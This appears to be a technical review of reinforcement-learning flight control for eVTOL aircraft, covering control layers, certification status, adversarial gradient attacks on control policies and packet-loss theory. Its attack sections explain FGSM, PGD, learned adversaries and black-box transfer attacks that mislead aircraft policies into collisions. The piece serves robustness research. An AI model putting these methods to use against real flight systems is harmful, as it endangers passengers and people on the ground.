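# Safety of Reinforcement-Learning Flight Control in Air Mobility under Gradient Attacks and Packet Loss

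## Learned flight control and the data it depends on

Advanced air mobility is the aviation industry's name for new electric, highly automated aircraft and the short flights they would make with passengers, cargo or parcels. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi et al., 2026) separates urban air mobility, meaning flights in and around one metropolitan area, from regional services that link smaller cities. The typical urban vehicle is the eVTOL, an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically and in many designs cruises on a wing. Delivery drones are smaller and carry no people, but they would share this low airspace.

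Most of this traffic does not exist yet. According to *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), a review in the trade publication Aviation International News, no eVTOL had a type certificate from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by 1 December 2026, and nobody had bought an air-taxi ticket in the United States. *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management* (Alvarez, Brittain and Young, 2024) reports that the FAA, NASA and the European regulator expect traffic in a local area to grow from one operation per hour to more than 100 at once. The paper argues that such density probably needs more automation, and that reinforcement learning is one way to provide it. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that turns observations into control actions.

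A policy computes its action from the data it receives. An attacker can change those data by small, calculated amounts, and radio messages can fail to arrive. How much either matters depends on which flight tasks the policy performs.

### The layers of control

Automatic flight divides into jobs that run at very different speeds. Inner-loop control is the fastest. It corrects attitude, rotation rates and thrust, often hundreds of times a second, to keep one aircraft stable. Guidance converts a route into headings, speeds and climb rates for the inner loop to follow. Tactical deconfliction changes heading, speed or height in flight to keep aircraft apart. When it fails, aircraft lose the required separation, which is called a conflict, though most conflicts end without a collision. Choosing where to land when the battery runs low or the weather worsens, which Alvarez and colleagues call contingency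 management, is slower still.

A pilot can close the inner control loop by hand on a conventional light aircraft, but generally not on an eVTOL. The Joby JAS4-1, an American air taxi for a pilot and four passengers, has six tilting electric engines whose thrust provides much of the control that rudders and ailerons provide on other aircraft. For this reason, the FAA's *Special Class Airworthiness Criteria for the Joby Aero, Inc. Model JAS4-1 Powered-Lift* (2024) count the engines and propellers as part of the flight control system. The agency also agreed with commenters that it should not be assumed a pilot could fly such an aircraft by controlling individual engines by hand. Warwick, in *FAA Testing New Approach To FBW Certification for eVTOLS*, calls digital fly-by-wire, in which a computer stands between the pilot's controls and the motors, essential to making this class of aircraft flyable.

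Every eVTOL already depends on software in its inner loop, whether or not any of that software is learned. A fault in the inner loop can cause loss of control within moments. A fault in tactical deconfliction leaves a stable aircraft flying towards another one, and a pilot, a ground controller or a second system may still have time to step in. Most published attack studies concern deconfliction, so their results are weak evidence of whether a learned inner loop would keep an aircraft upright.

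### Reinforcement learning with one aircraft

Suppose a controller must keep an eVTOL hovering at 30 metres in gusty air. The state, s, is the aircraft's true height, vertical speed, tilt and battery charge. The observation, o, is the sensor readings of the state, which may differ from the true values. An action, a, is something the controller can do, in this case change the total thrust. After each action, the designer's formula scores the result with a single number, the reward, r. A simple choice is minus the square of the height error in metres, with a heavy extra penalty for hitting the ground. An aircraft one metre too low then loses 1 point per time step, and an aircraft three metres too low loses 9.

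Training consists of trial and error, nearly always in a simulator, where crashes are free. The algorithm adjusts the policy so that total reward over the flight rises. The usual mathematical frame is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. Because later rewards are less certain, the algorithm discounts them and maximises

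r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

The action value, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state, E means the average over chance events such as gusts, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Anyone who knows Q can read the best policy straight off it by taking the action with the highest value.

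Suppose the aircraft has sunk to 29 metres, where Q is −2 for more thrust, −6 for no change and −15 for less thrust. The policy adds thrust and the aircraft recovers. If the height reading is 31 metres while the aircraft is still at 29, the policy uses the values for 31 metres, where less thrust scores best, and the aircraft sinks further. The network works correctly in both cases, but in the second its input is wrong.

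When there are few states and actions, Q can be stored in a table. Alvarez and colleagues describe how ACAS X, the FAA's new family of collision-avoidance systems for airliners, rotorcraft and drones, uses such tables. Its designers specified the probability of every transition between states, then computed the Q-tables by value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values converge. Alvarez and colleagues class this as machine learning, though the table is calculated from a known model, without trial and error. ACAS X handles collision avoidance and does not stabilise the aircraft.

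The main drawback of tables is their size. Seven variables with 20 levels each already give 1.28 billion states, so the FAA's programme office also studied neural networks as a replacement. According to Alvarez and colleagues in 2024, those networks had failed to match the published standards' balance between safety and alerts, even with the same training environment and aircraft encounter models.

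Two families of methods recur in the research literature. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table of Q values with a neural network that outputs one Q value for each action on a fixed list, such as turn left, hold course or turn right. This suits deconfliction, where a few manoeuvres are often enough. Inner-loop control usually needs continuous actions, which an actor-critic method such as deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) can provide. It trains one network, the actor, to output continuous quantities such as the thrust of each motor, and a second, the critic, to estimate Q, which gives the direction in which to adjust the actor.

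A learned policy can decide where an aircraft goes without controlling its attitude or thrust, as in the experiment by Alvarez and colleagues. At each time step, their agent could let a simulated air taxi continue, send it to another landing site or return it to its departure point. The team trained it in stages, first to reach the destination, then to divert when energy ran low, then to allow for no-fly zones and for navigation too poor to reach the next waypoint. The traffic came from 40 days of synthetic flights by a fleet of 100 aircraft. The team varied the starting energy between 20 and 250 kilowatt-hours, which gave flights of 2 to 41 minutes on average, so that the agent would experience complete energy failure during training.

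### Where each input comes from

Gyroscopes and accelerometers inside the airframe measure rotation and acceleration directly, without an outside signal, and this is most of what the inner loop requires. They are less suited to estimating position, because the computer has to integrate acceleration twice and small errors accumulate. An uncorrected accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, puts the position estimate out by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 kilometres after ten.

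Satellite navigation (GNSS, the general term for GPS and its Chinese, Russian and European counterparts) supplies the correction. A Kalman filter combines satellite and inertial data, weighting each according to its expected error. In a loosely coupled design, the receiver first calculates its position from the signals of several satellites, then passes that position to the filter. In a tightly coupled design, the filter uses the raw satellite measurements, which Ghazanfari and colleagues report works better in streets where buildings block or reflect the signals. Cameras, lidar (ranging by laser) and radar can help locate the aircraft when satellite signals fail.

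Positions of other aircraft come largely from ADS-B, a system in which each aircraft broadcasts its identity, position and velocity to anyone in range. The messages travel in plain text, so a transmitter on the ground can send messages for nonexistent aircraft or flood the channel until real messages get lost. The broadcast position normally comes from the sender's satellite receiver, so if false signals mislead that receiver, the aircraft broadcasts the wrong position to every aircraft nearby. Ground radar provides a partial check on these positions and also detects aircraft that broadcast nothing.

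The command link connects the aircraft to a remote pilot or a control centre. It is already used in trials. AIN reports that Reliable Robotics, an American developer, has flown an automated Cessna Caravan at Albuquerque with its remote pilot in Mountain View, California, and a safety pilot on board. Ghazanfari and colleagues state that eVTOL links need data rates of up to 100 megabits per second for remote piloting and delays as short as 10 milliseconds for safety-critical manoeuvres. The threats they list include jamming during handovers between ground stations, sudden delays while roaming and forged commands.

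The layers therefore respond very differently when the radio network goes silent.

| Layer | Main inputs | Without a radio network |
|---|---|---|
| Inner loop | Onboard gyroscopes, accelerometers, airspeed and motor sensors | Continues |
| Guidance | Own position and a stored route | Continues on the stored route, but receives no new instructions |
| Tactical deconfliction | ADS-B, ground surveillance, sometimes onboard radar or cameras | Loses most traffic data; only onboard sensors remain, if the aircraft has them |
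| Remote command | Command link | Stops; onboard rules must take over |

Satellite navigation falls outside this scheme because it is a one-way signal from space, and either it or the network can fail while the other works. Losing it affects guidance first. In a hover, the loss can also affect the inner loop, because holding still over the ground requires an estimate of ground speed, and inertial sensors alone give a good one only briefly.

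The top row also assumes that the control computer is on board. A laboratory drone that gets its motor commands by radio from a computer on the ground loses its inner loop when the link fails. Messages can also be lost inside an aircraft, where computers communicate over internal data buses. Ghazanfari and colleagues include denial-of-service attacks on one such bus, ARINC 429, among the threats they list.

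### Wrong data and missing data

GNSS spoofing uses false satellite signals to make a receiver report the wrong position. Jamming drowns out the real signals, so the receiver has no position to report. A control system's chances of handling wrong data are quite different from its chances of handling missing data.

A wrong value arrives on time and in the right format, so the policy turns it into an action, as in the hover example. The error goes unnoticed unless an independent sensor gives a different reading. Studies of deliberate attacks usually limit the size of the error with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any input. In a gradient attack, the attacker uses the derivative of the policy's network, or of a copy, to compute a change that makes the action worse. A small change can do disproportionate damage because the attacker chooses its direction.

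The software can at least detect a missing value, using a clock or a message counter, and switch to another sensor or a cautious manoeuvre. Packet loss is usually measured by the packet loss rate, p, the share of messages that do not arrive in time to be used. These losses are often independent of what the policy is doing at that moment, although someone jamming the signal can choose when to do so.

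The distinction between missing and wrong data blurs once software has to handle a gap. The simplest remedy, hold-last-value, reuses the last message received when the next one is lost, which turns missing data into wrong data. The fastest aircraft type in the simulation by Alvarez and colleagues flies at up to 174 knots, or about 90 metres per second. If its messages stop at that speed and its neighbours keep using its last position, that position is off by 90 metres after one second and 450 metres after five. Two such aircraft flying head-on approach each other at twice that speed. A filter that rejects suspicious messages has the opposite effect, turning wrong data into missing data, and if it is too strict it also discards good messages.

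### What flies the aircraft nearest to approval

The leading candidates in the United States are still some way from certification. AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) reports that Joby expects FAA pilots to begin training on its aircraft in the first half of 2027, before the flight tests that count towards a type certificate. Archer has not yet flown its Midnight aircraft from hover into wingborne flight with a pilot on board, and the experimental certificate it received in November 2026 covers only runway take-offs and landings.

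Joby's air taxi has a pilot, and public descriptions suggest that its controls are conventionally engineered. *Joby S4*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, describes three redundant fly-by-wire computers and two sets of control laws, the explicit rules that convert stick movements into commands for motors and control surfaces. In the hover setting, the pilot pulls the right-hand stick back to rise and releases it to stop in the air. If an engine fails, the software cuts thrust on others to keep the aircraft balanced. Aerospace America's *Joby* traces this style of control to the F-35B fighter, whose pilot uses a single set of controls while a computer rotates the engine nozzle. AOPA's article makes no mention of a learned component, but it is a few years old, from when Joby still hoped to enter service in 2025, and the control software may have changed since.

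Joby also develops autonomous flight on other aircraft. Joby Aviation's *Joby Caps Year of Flight, Demonstrating Global Commercial Readiness* (2025) reports that its Superpilot system flew more than 7,000 miles in a US defence exercise. In 2026, the company flew an autonomous Cessna across the country with a safety pilot on board. But an autonomous aircraft does not necessarily use learned control. Ordinary autopilots have followed routes for decades using equations written by engineers, and a fully pilotless aircraft can do the same.

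This matters most in China, where a pilotless passenger aircraft already has its approvals. EHang's *EH216-S Completes Central Asia’s First Pilotless Human-Carrying eVTOL Flight* (2026) lists a type certificate, a production certificate and a standard airworthiness certificate from the Civil Aviation Administration of China for the EH216-S, and describes the aircraft as commercially operated. *Ehang absolviert ersten öffentlichen Flug mit neuem Flugtaxi VT-35* (2026), from the German trade press, also reports the certificates and dates the full set to spring 2025. EHang's own wording on the scale of the service varies. In a June 2026 statement, EHang (2026) described "routine commercial trial services" in Guangzhou and Hefei and reported more than 90,000 flights in total by May.

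Other Chinese designs are close to certification or serve a different purpose. Global Times' *China’s AutoFlight receives first overseas validation for eVTOL in Indonesia* covers a two-tonne uncrewed eVTOL that has Chinese and Indonesian type approval but carries cargo. Aviation Week's *Aerofugia Links Battery Gains, Pilot Oversight In AE200 eVTOL Push* gives late 2026 as the earliest certification date for the AE200-100, whose maker is still discussing the role of the human pilot.

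Announcing a Hong Kong demonstration of the EH216-S passenger aircraft in August 2026, EHang (2026) said that the aircraft flew along pre-programmed routes and showed "autonomous flight control capabilities". Because the routes were pre-programmed, no learned policy chose the path on those flights. The flight computer could have used either a classical control law or a trained network to turn that path into rotor commands, since both fit EHang's description.

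None of these accounts describes a learned flight-control policy in an approved passenger aircraft. Learned controllers have stabilised research aircraft in flight, but that is far short of carrying passengers under a certificate, which has its own evidence requirements. The EH216-S probably also uses a conventional inner loop, given how long such methods have been in use, but this is a guess until EHang or the Chinese regulator publishes a description of the flight-control software.

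## Gradient attacks on a control policy: the theory

An attack on a learned policy's observations poses the same mathematical problem whichever layer the policy controls. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists observation attacks among the most studied types. Researchers developed most of the theory on Atari games and simulated walking robots. Keeping a walking robot upright is more like inner-loop control than tactical deconfliction, but it is still quite different from flying.

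### A true state and a false observation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It is an ordinary decision process, like that of the hovering eVTOL, plus an adversary, ν, that replaces the true observation with a false one. Each time step runs as follows:

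1. The aircraft is in state s.
2. The adversary chooses a false observation õ = ν(s) from B(s), the set of permitted ones.
3. The policy chooses its action a on the basis of õ.
4. The aircraft moves from s, its true state, to s′, and the reward depends on s, a and s′.

In the experiments, B(s) contains every observation within the perturbation budget ε. The attacker cannot directly change the wind, the motors or the aircraft's position, and does damage only by influencing the policy's actions. The robust Markov decision process is a different model, in which the observation is correct but the physics varies. It suits cases such as an unknown payload or a worn motor.

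For a fixed policy, the worst case obeys an equation much like Bellman's:

V(s) = min E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

V(s) is the expected return from state s under attack, the minimum is taken over the false observations in B(s), and E averages over the policy's choice of action and chance events. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying the equation repeatedly converges to the worst-case return, and that some adversary achieves it. For a small problem, a designer can therefore compute exactly how much an attacker could reduce the return.

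Their smallest example has three states and two actions. One action is right in the first state, and the other is right in the remaining two. The right action gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the best policy without an attack has a return of 100. An adversary that can report any state as any other can make that policy choose wrongly every time, which reduces its return to 0. A policy that chooses between the actions with equal probability ignores its observation, so its expected return is 50 with or without the attack.

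A third policy always takes the action that suits the second and third states, so it earns 100 from those two and 0 from the first. No policy based only on the current observation can match or beat both this policy and the coin-flip policy from every starting state. The problem therefore has no optimal policy in the usual sense, whereas an ordinary finite decision process always has one.

### One gradient step

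Training a neural network means computing how its error changes with each weight, then adjusting the weights to reduce the error. An attacker can run the same calculation on the inputs, leaving the weights alone and moving the inputs so that the error grows. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for image classifiers:

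x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the error that training reduces. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry for each input. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so every input moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the error.

A policy has no correct label, so the attacker uses its preferred action instead. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, did this to a deep Q-network that steers one aircraft past others, which is a deconfliction task. The calculation has four steps:

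1. Feed the true observation o to the network and note a*, the action with the highest Q value.
2. Compute J, the cross-entropy between the network's preferences and a distribution that puts all its weight on a*. J is small when the network clearly favours a*.
3. Calculate the derivative of J with respect to each input.
4. Shift every input by ε in the direction of its derivative's sign, and pass the result to the policy.

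This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, which is cheap enough to repeat throughout a flight.

Such a small change can matter because its effects add up across the inputs. Suppose the Q value of a* depends on 20 inputs, all scaled to similar ranges, and changes by 0.05 per unit change in each. With ε = 0.03, changing one input can lower the value by 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015. The attacker picks the sign of each change so that all 20 lower the value, for a total of 20 × 0.0015 = 0.03.

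Sensor noise, unlike the attacker, might shift each input independently by a random amount between −0.03 and +0.03. Uniform noise on that range has a standard deviation of 0.03/√3, or about 0.017, so each input has a random effect of about 0.0009 on the value. Some effects raise the value and others lower it. Their variances add, so the total has a standard deviation of about √20 × 0.0009, or 0.004.

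If the value of a* is 0.02 above the next-best action's value, and the attack does not change that second value, lowering the value of a* by 0.03 is enough to switch the action. Random noise would have to deviate by more than five standard deviations to do the same, which almost never happens.

The aligned total grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, while the random total grows in proportion to √n. With equal gradients, the attack is √(3n) times as large as one standard deviation of noise, or about 8 times for 20 inputs and 34 times for 376, the number in a standard simulated humanoid. This ratio shrinks when few inputs matter, falling to √3 if only one input has a nonzero gradient. Other things being equal, a policy with a handful of inputs is less exposed to this effect than one that reads the positions and velocities of a dozen other aircraft.

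This analysis treats the network as linear near the observation. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are "too linear" to resist such changes, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this the generally accepted explanation of adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption and found significantly more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The alignment argument still holds for a small enough ε, but over a full step the actual shift can differ from the calculated one.

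### Repeating the step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) copes with the curvature by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each. For policies with continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues use a version that searches for the action with the lowest Q value. With the sign rule, it reads:

õₖ₊₁ = clip( õₖ − η · sign(∇ Q(s, π(õₖ))) )

The search starts from the true observation, õ₀ = o, with step size η, and the gradient is taken with respect to õₖ. Clipping is the projection in the method's name. It moves any input that is more than ε from its true value back to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 0.03 and η = 0.01, an input can reach the limit in three steps, but it reverses direction if the derivative with respect to it changes sign on the way. A single step with η = ε is FGSM applied to Q.

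The true state s stays fixed inside Q. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier attack by Pattanaik and colleagues let s vary with the observation, and that correcting this made the attack more successful. In the hover example, the aircraft is at 29 metres whatever the altimeter reads. The attacker needs the reading that leads to the worst thrust for an aircraft at that height, which may not be the reading that describes the worst situation.

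The method also needs a good estimate of Q, because the gradient of a poorly trained one points in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues offer two alternatives. Their maximal action difference attack does without Q and searches for the false observation that changes the action most. The difference is smallest at the true observation, so the gradient there is zero, and the search adds a little random noise to move away from that point. Their robust Sarsa attack learns a new Q from the policy's observed behavior, with a penalty that keeps small changes in action from causing spurious jumps in value.

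On a simulated two-legged walker with ε = 0.05, the maximal action difference attack lowered the average reward only from 4,620 to 4,469, while Robust Sarsa lowered it to 914. This suggests that the direction in which an action changes can matter much more than the size of the change. Extra gradient steps may add little by comparison. In *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), replacing FGSM with PGD on the Atari game Seaquest lowered the victim's performance only from 0.80 to 0.76 on the paper's scale.

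### What the closed loop adds

Each wrong action in flight changes the state from which the next one starts, so perturbations compound along the trajectory, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. In image classification, by contrast, misreading one photograph doesn't affect the next. In flight, errors that keep the same direction add up over time, much as aligned perturbations add up across inputs. An attack that causes a constant error of 0.1 m/s² in an aircraft's sideways acceleration moves it 5 metres in ten seconds. If the error changes direction at random every tenth of a second, the typical displacement over the same period is about 0.6 metres.

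This calculation leaves out feedback. A policy normally corrects drift that shows up in its observations, and an attacker with a small ε cannot hide a large drift. If ε is half a metre, an aircraft 5 metres off course still appears at least 4.5 metres off course. A small-ε attack can therefore cause a large deviation only if the policy acts badly on observations that are nearly right.

Attackers also have to choose their moment, since altering every message makes detection more likely. Wang and colleagues, whose traffic simulations found that a few well-timed perturbations can cause as many collisions as constant ones, treat this as a budget. The attacker sets kₜ to 1 for an attack at step t and to 0 otherwise, and minimises the policy's return subject to

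k₀ + k₁ + … + k_T₋₁ ≤ N

where N is the number of attacks allowed over T steps. Two aircraft ten kilometres apart can usually turn either way without harm. The same wrong turn 15 seconds before their closest approach may leave no time to recover. One method that Wang and colleagues cite, by Lin and colleagues, uses the strength of the policy's preference for its best action as a guide, since a strong preference suggests that the choice matters. But a strong preference is also the hardest to overturn with a small ε.

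FGSM and PGD choose the worst change for the present step and ignore later steps. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls such attacks myopic. In its illustration, a myopic attacker only keeps the agent from its best action, while an attacker who plans ahead leads it into a trap. In air traffic, the second kind of attacker might cause a series of turns that each look harmless but together leave the aircraft with no safe direction.

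Planning of this kind is a reinforcement-learning problem. The adversary's action is the false observation, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network as the adversary to reduce the victim's total reward. The network reads the true state and outputs a change to every input, the software clips each change to ε, and the victim acts on the result. The method does not use the victim's gradients.

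The team tested it on four simulated robots, using policies trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common actor-critic method. The table gives the average reward over 50 runs and, for robust Sarsa and the trained adversary, the lowest result across several settings.

| Robot | ε | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
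| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

Random noise reduced the reward by between 7% and 34%, and the calculated attacks reduced it far more. The trained adversary produced the lowest average reward on every robot, although on Walker2d the gap between it and robust Sarsa was smaller than the spread between runs. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the trained adversary drove the reward below zero, which means that the robots moved away from their goal, whereas the gradient-based attacks only brought them nearly to a halt.

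This weakness can exist without a neural network. Zhang and colleagues (2021) also computed the best policy for a small grid with one target and several traps, and stored it as a table. An adversary that could report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one repeatedly drove the agent into a trap. A policy with a memory of past observations almost cancelled the attack.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that planning can find an optimal attack on a fixed policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. But the problem is very large when the observations are camera images. Sun and colleagues keep the work manageable by dividing it in two. A learned "director" chooses which way to push the victim's action, and an "actor", which does not learn, uses the victim's network to find an observation that pushes the action that way. On Atari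 games, the director handles at most 18 action probabilities instead of a whole image.

### How much return an attack can cost

Zhang and colleagues (2020) also proved a limit on the damage. It depends on the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. If a false observation changes a policy's probabilities from 90% left and 10% right to 80% and 20%, the distance is 0.1. Let D be the largest distance that any permitted false observation can cause in any state, and R the largest absolute reward in a single step. Then

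lost return ≤ α · D, with α = 2[ 1 + γ/(1−γ)² ] · R

For γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the constant α is 19,802.

That constant contains a small slip. The proof treats the policy under attack as a second policy and applies a theorem by Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, which bounds the difference in return between any two policies. The theorem divides its first term by 1−γ, and the later proof omits the division. With the division restored, the constant for R = 1 becomes

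2/(1−γ) + 2γ/(1−γ)² = 2/(1−γ)²

which is 20,000 for γ = 0.99, about 1% higher than the printed value.

With rewards between −1 and 1, returns lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200. The bound is below this maximum only when D is less than 1−γ, which is 0.01 here. For the change from 90% to 80%, the bound is 2,000, ten times the largest possible loss. A deep Q-network always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so D is either 0 or 1. If one permitted observation changes the action in even one state, the bound jumps from 0 to 20,000.

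A DDPG policy also gives one definite action for each observation, so Zhang and colleagues (2020) add random noise with standard deviation σ before measuring the distance. For a small shift d in the action, the total variation distance is about 0.4 d/σ. Their printed coefficient is twice as large because it omits the factor of one half in the definition. With γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if the attack moves the action by less than about 2.5% of σ. This makes it practically useless as a guarantee for a flight controller, although it motivated a training method that penalises such shifts.

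The bound is so loose because it has to cover irreversible mistakes. If D is 0.01, the action may differ in about one step in 100. A discount factor of 0.99 gives weight to roughly the next 100 steps, and the chance of at least one different action in that time is about 63%. The theorem does not rule out that this one action crashes the aircraft.

A more useful estimate follows from an identity that Achiam and colleagues take from Kakade and Langford (2002). The lost return equals the average value lost to wrong actions, over the states visited under attack, divided by 1−γ. In the example with 20 inputs, the attack can change the chosen action only if its Q value exceeds the alternative's by 0.03 or less. If the network's Q values were exact and the same gradients applied in every state, each wrong action would lose at most 0.03, and the total loss could not exceed 0.03/0.01 = 3, out of a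 possible 200.

Actual networks can do far worse. Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked a deep Q-network that played Pong perfectly, with a score of 21, using ten-step PGD and an ε of 1/255 of the range of pixel brightness. Under attack, the network lost every point and scored −21. Such a small change to the picture hardly alters where the ball is, so the network probably failed because its values change much more sharply with the pixels than the true consequences do.

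### What the attacker has to know

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients directly. Sun and colleagues assume the attacker has this access but does not know the physics of the environment and has to learn them by watching the victim.

An attacker without the weights can train a copy of the policy, compute the perturbation on the copy and apply it to the original. This depends on transfer, the tendency of separately trained networks to share weaknesses. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) covers attackers who know everything about the training except the random starting weights, and others who do not know the training algorithm or its settings either.

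How well perturbations transfer between policies varies widely. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, found that more than 70% of the perturbations made for one deep Q-network also affected a second. But the second network had a similar architecture and learned from the same recorded games, conditions that strongly favour the attacker. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) compares several controllers for the same simulated hopping robot. Perturbed states made for a PPO policy carried over to a policy trained with another method, A2C, in 98% of cases, but those made for the A2C policy carried over to the PPO policy in only 13%.

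An attacker can start copying a policy with fairly few recorded demonstrations. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) describes copies that start from 1,000 to 5,000 demonstrations, and the attacker then runs FGSM on the copy. Some weaknesses may not depend on the particular policy. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites work by Korkmaz on Atari games in which even robustly trained agents were susceptible to perturbations along policy-independent directions.

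An attacker who can only observe behaviour can train an adversary as Zhang and colleagues (2021) did, but this takes a great many runs with the victim, including runs in which it fails. For an aircraft, that requires a good simulator running the real policy. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who needs only recordings of safe operation to prepare, and these may come from a different controller. The attacker uses them to build a substitute policy and a model of the safety limits without querying the victim. During the attack, however, the attacker must still read and alter the observation at every control step.

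### Whether gradients describe a real threat

That last requirement leads to a common objection, that gradient attacks assume too much precision and sometimes too small an error. Someone who can read every input and overwrite it before each control step has probably broken into the flight computer already, and could command the motors directly. Attackers outside the aircraft have much less precise tools. GNSS spoofing shifts the reported position and everything the navigation filter derives from it, so the attacker cannot choose 20 separate signs. It can also produce errors far larger than the ε of a typical study.

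Defenders of the method reply that it is a worst-case test and does not have to resemble a likely attack. Nobody can list every sensor fault, gust and forged message in advance. If a policy stays safe under the most harmful change within ε, it also stays safe under any other error within ε, whether an attacker or a faulty sensor causes it.

The reply holds for the true worst case, but a gradient search may not find that case. A tester who tried only the maximal action difference attack on the two-legged walker would have seen the reward fall by 3% and might have passed a policy that loses 80% under the robust Sarsa attack. So although a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. Showing that no change within ε is harmful requires a robustness certificate, which does not cover larger errors.

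Hardening a policy against one kind of disturbance does not necessarily help against another. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) tested simulated drones under GNSS spoofing that was absent from their training. The paper's method, which trains on gradient attacks of increasing strength, generalised well to this spoofing. But when the spoofing used a fixed offset, a policy trained with the best of the established robust-training methods completed fewer missions than one with no robust training.

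## Lost packets in a control loop: the theory

The attacks described so far give the policy a false observation at every time step, whereas packet loss deprives it of new observations. Control engineers have studied this problem since at least 1969, mostly for linear systems with a known model. A learned policy meets neither condition, but the older results still show how short a gap an unstable aircraft can tolerate and how much software can compensate for it. They apply most directly to an inner loop that depends on a radio link, like that of a laboratory drone with its computer on the ground, while deconfliction behaves differently under packet loss.

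### Independent and bursty loss

The simplest model assumes that each message is lost with probability p, independently of the others. On real radio links, losses often come in bursts. A drone that flies behind a building, for example, may lose message after message until it comes out on the other side. *Capacity of a Burst-Noise Channel* (1960) introduced a model for such bursts, on the grounds that independent trials fail to reproduce them. Engineers now use this model and call it the Gilbert-Elliott model.

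In its simplest version, the link is either up and delivers everything, or down and delivers nothing. Before each message, a link that is up goes down with probability f, and a link that is down comes back with probability c. Pieper and Voran (2023), in *Relationships between Gilbert-Elliot Burst Error Model Parameters and Error Statistics*, convert these into two quantities that an engineer can measure:

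average loss rate p = f/(f + c)

mean outage = 1/c messages

An outage is an unbroken run of lost messages. If each message is lost independently with probability p, the mean outage length is 1/(1 − p) messages. The table compares two links that each send 50 messages per second and lose 10% of them. The 10% is illustrative, not measured.

| | Independent loss | Bursty loss, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
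| Mean outage | 1.1 messages (0.02 s) | 10 messages (0.2 s) |
| A new outage begins | 4.5 times a second | Every 2 seconds |
| An outage of 10 or more messages begins | Once in 7 years | Every 5 seconds |

According to *The Burst Failure Influence on the H∞ Norm* (2018), the average loss rate is usually all a designer knows about the network. The table shows that this rate gives little information about long outages.

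Pieper and Voran also describe versions in which a good link occasionally loses a message and a bad one still delivers a few. These suit a moving receiver that passes in and out of radio shadow. Faster motion may make the bursts shorter and more frequent, so a hovering drone and a passing air taxi could have different outages on the same street.

### Filling the gap

When a command fails to reach the motors, the onboard software commonly applies zero input, repeats the last command (hold-last-value), or uses a command that a model predicted in advance. Zero input means adding no correction to the steady thrust that keeps the aircraft up, so the motors keep running.

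In a simplified case, suppose a drone's tilt grows by 6% between messages if nothing corrects it. The drone is tilted by 1 degree when a command arrives that levels it in one step. If the next message is lost, zero input leaves the drone level. Hold-last-value repeats the correction and tilts the drone 1.06 degrees the other way, and a second consecutive loss increases the tilt to about 2.2 degrees.

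So holding looks worse here, but that depends on the task. In *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, Schenato (2009) compared the two strategies on linear systems, each with its best gain (the factor that converts an error into a correction). Zero input always performs better when large corrections carry no penalty. For a system whose error grows by 20% per step over a link that loses half its messages, his formulas give a total penalty of 3.6 with zero input and 8.2 with holding. The best gain for holding is also much weaker, −0.375 against −1.2, because the motors may repeat a correction several times. Holding performs better when large corrections are heavily penalized and losses are rare, because the right command then changes little from one step to the next.

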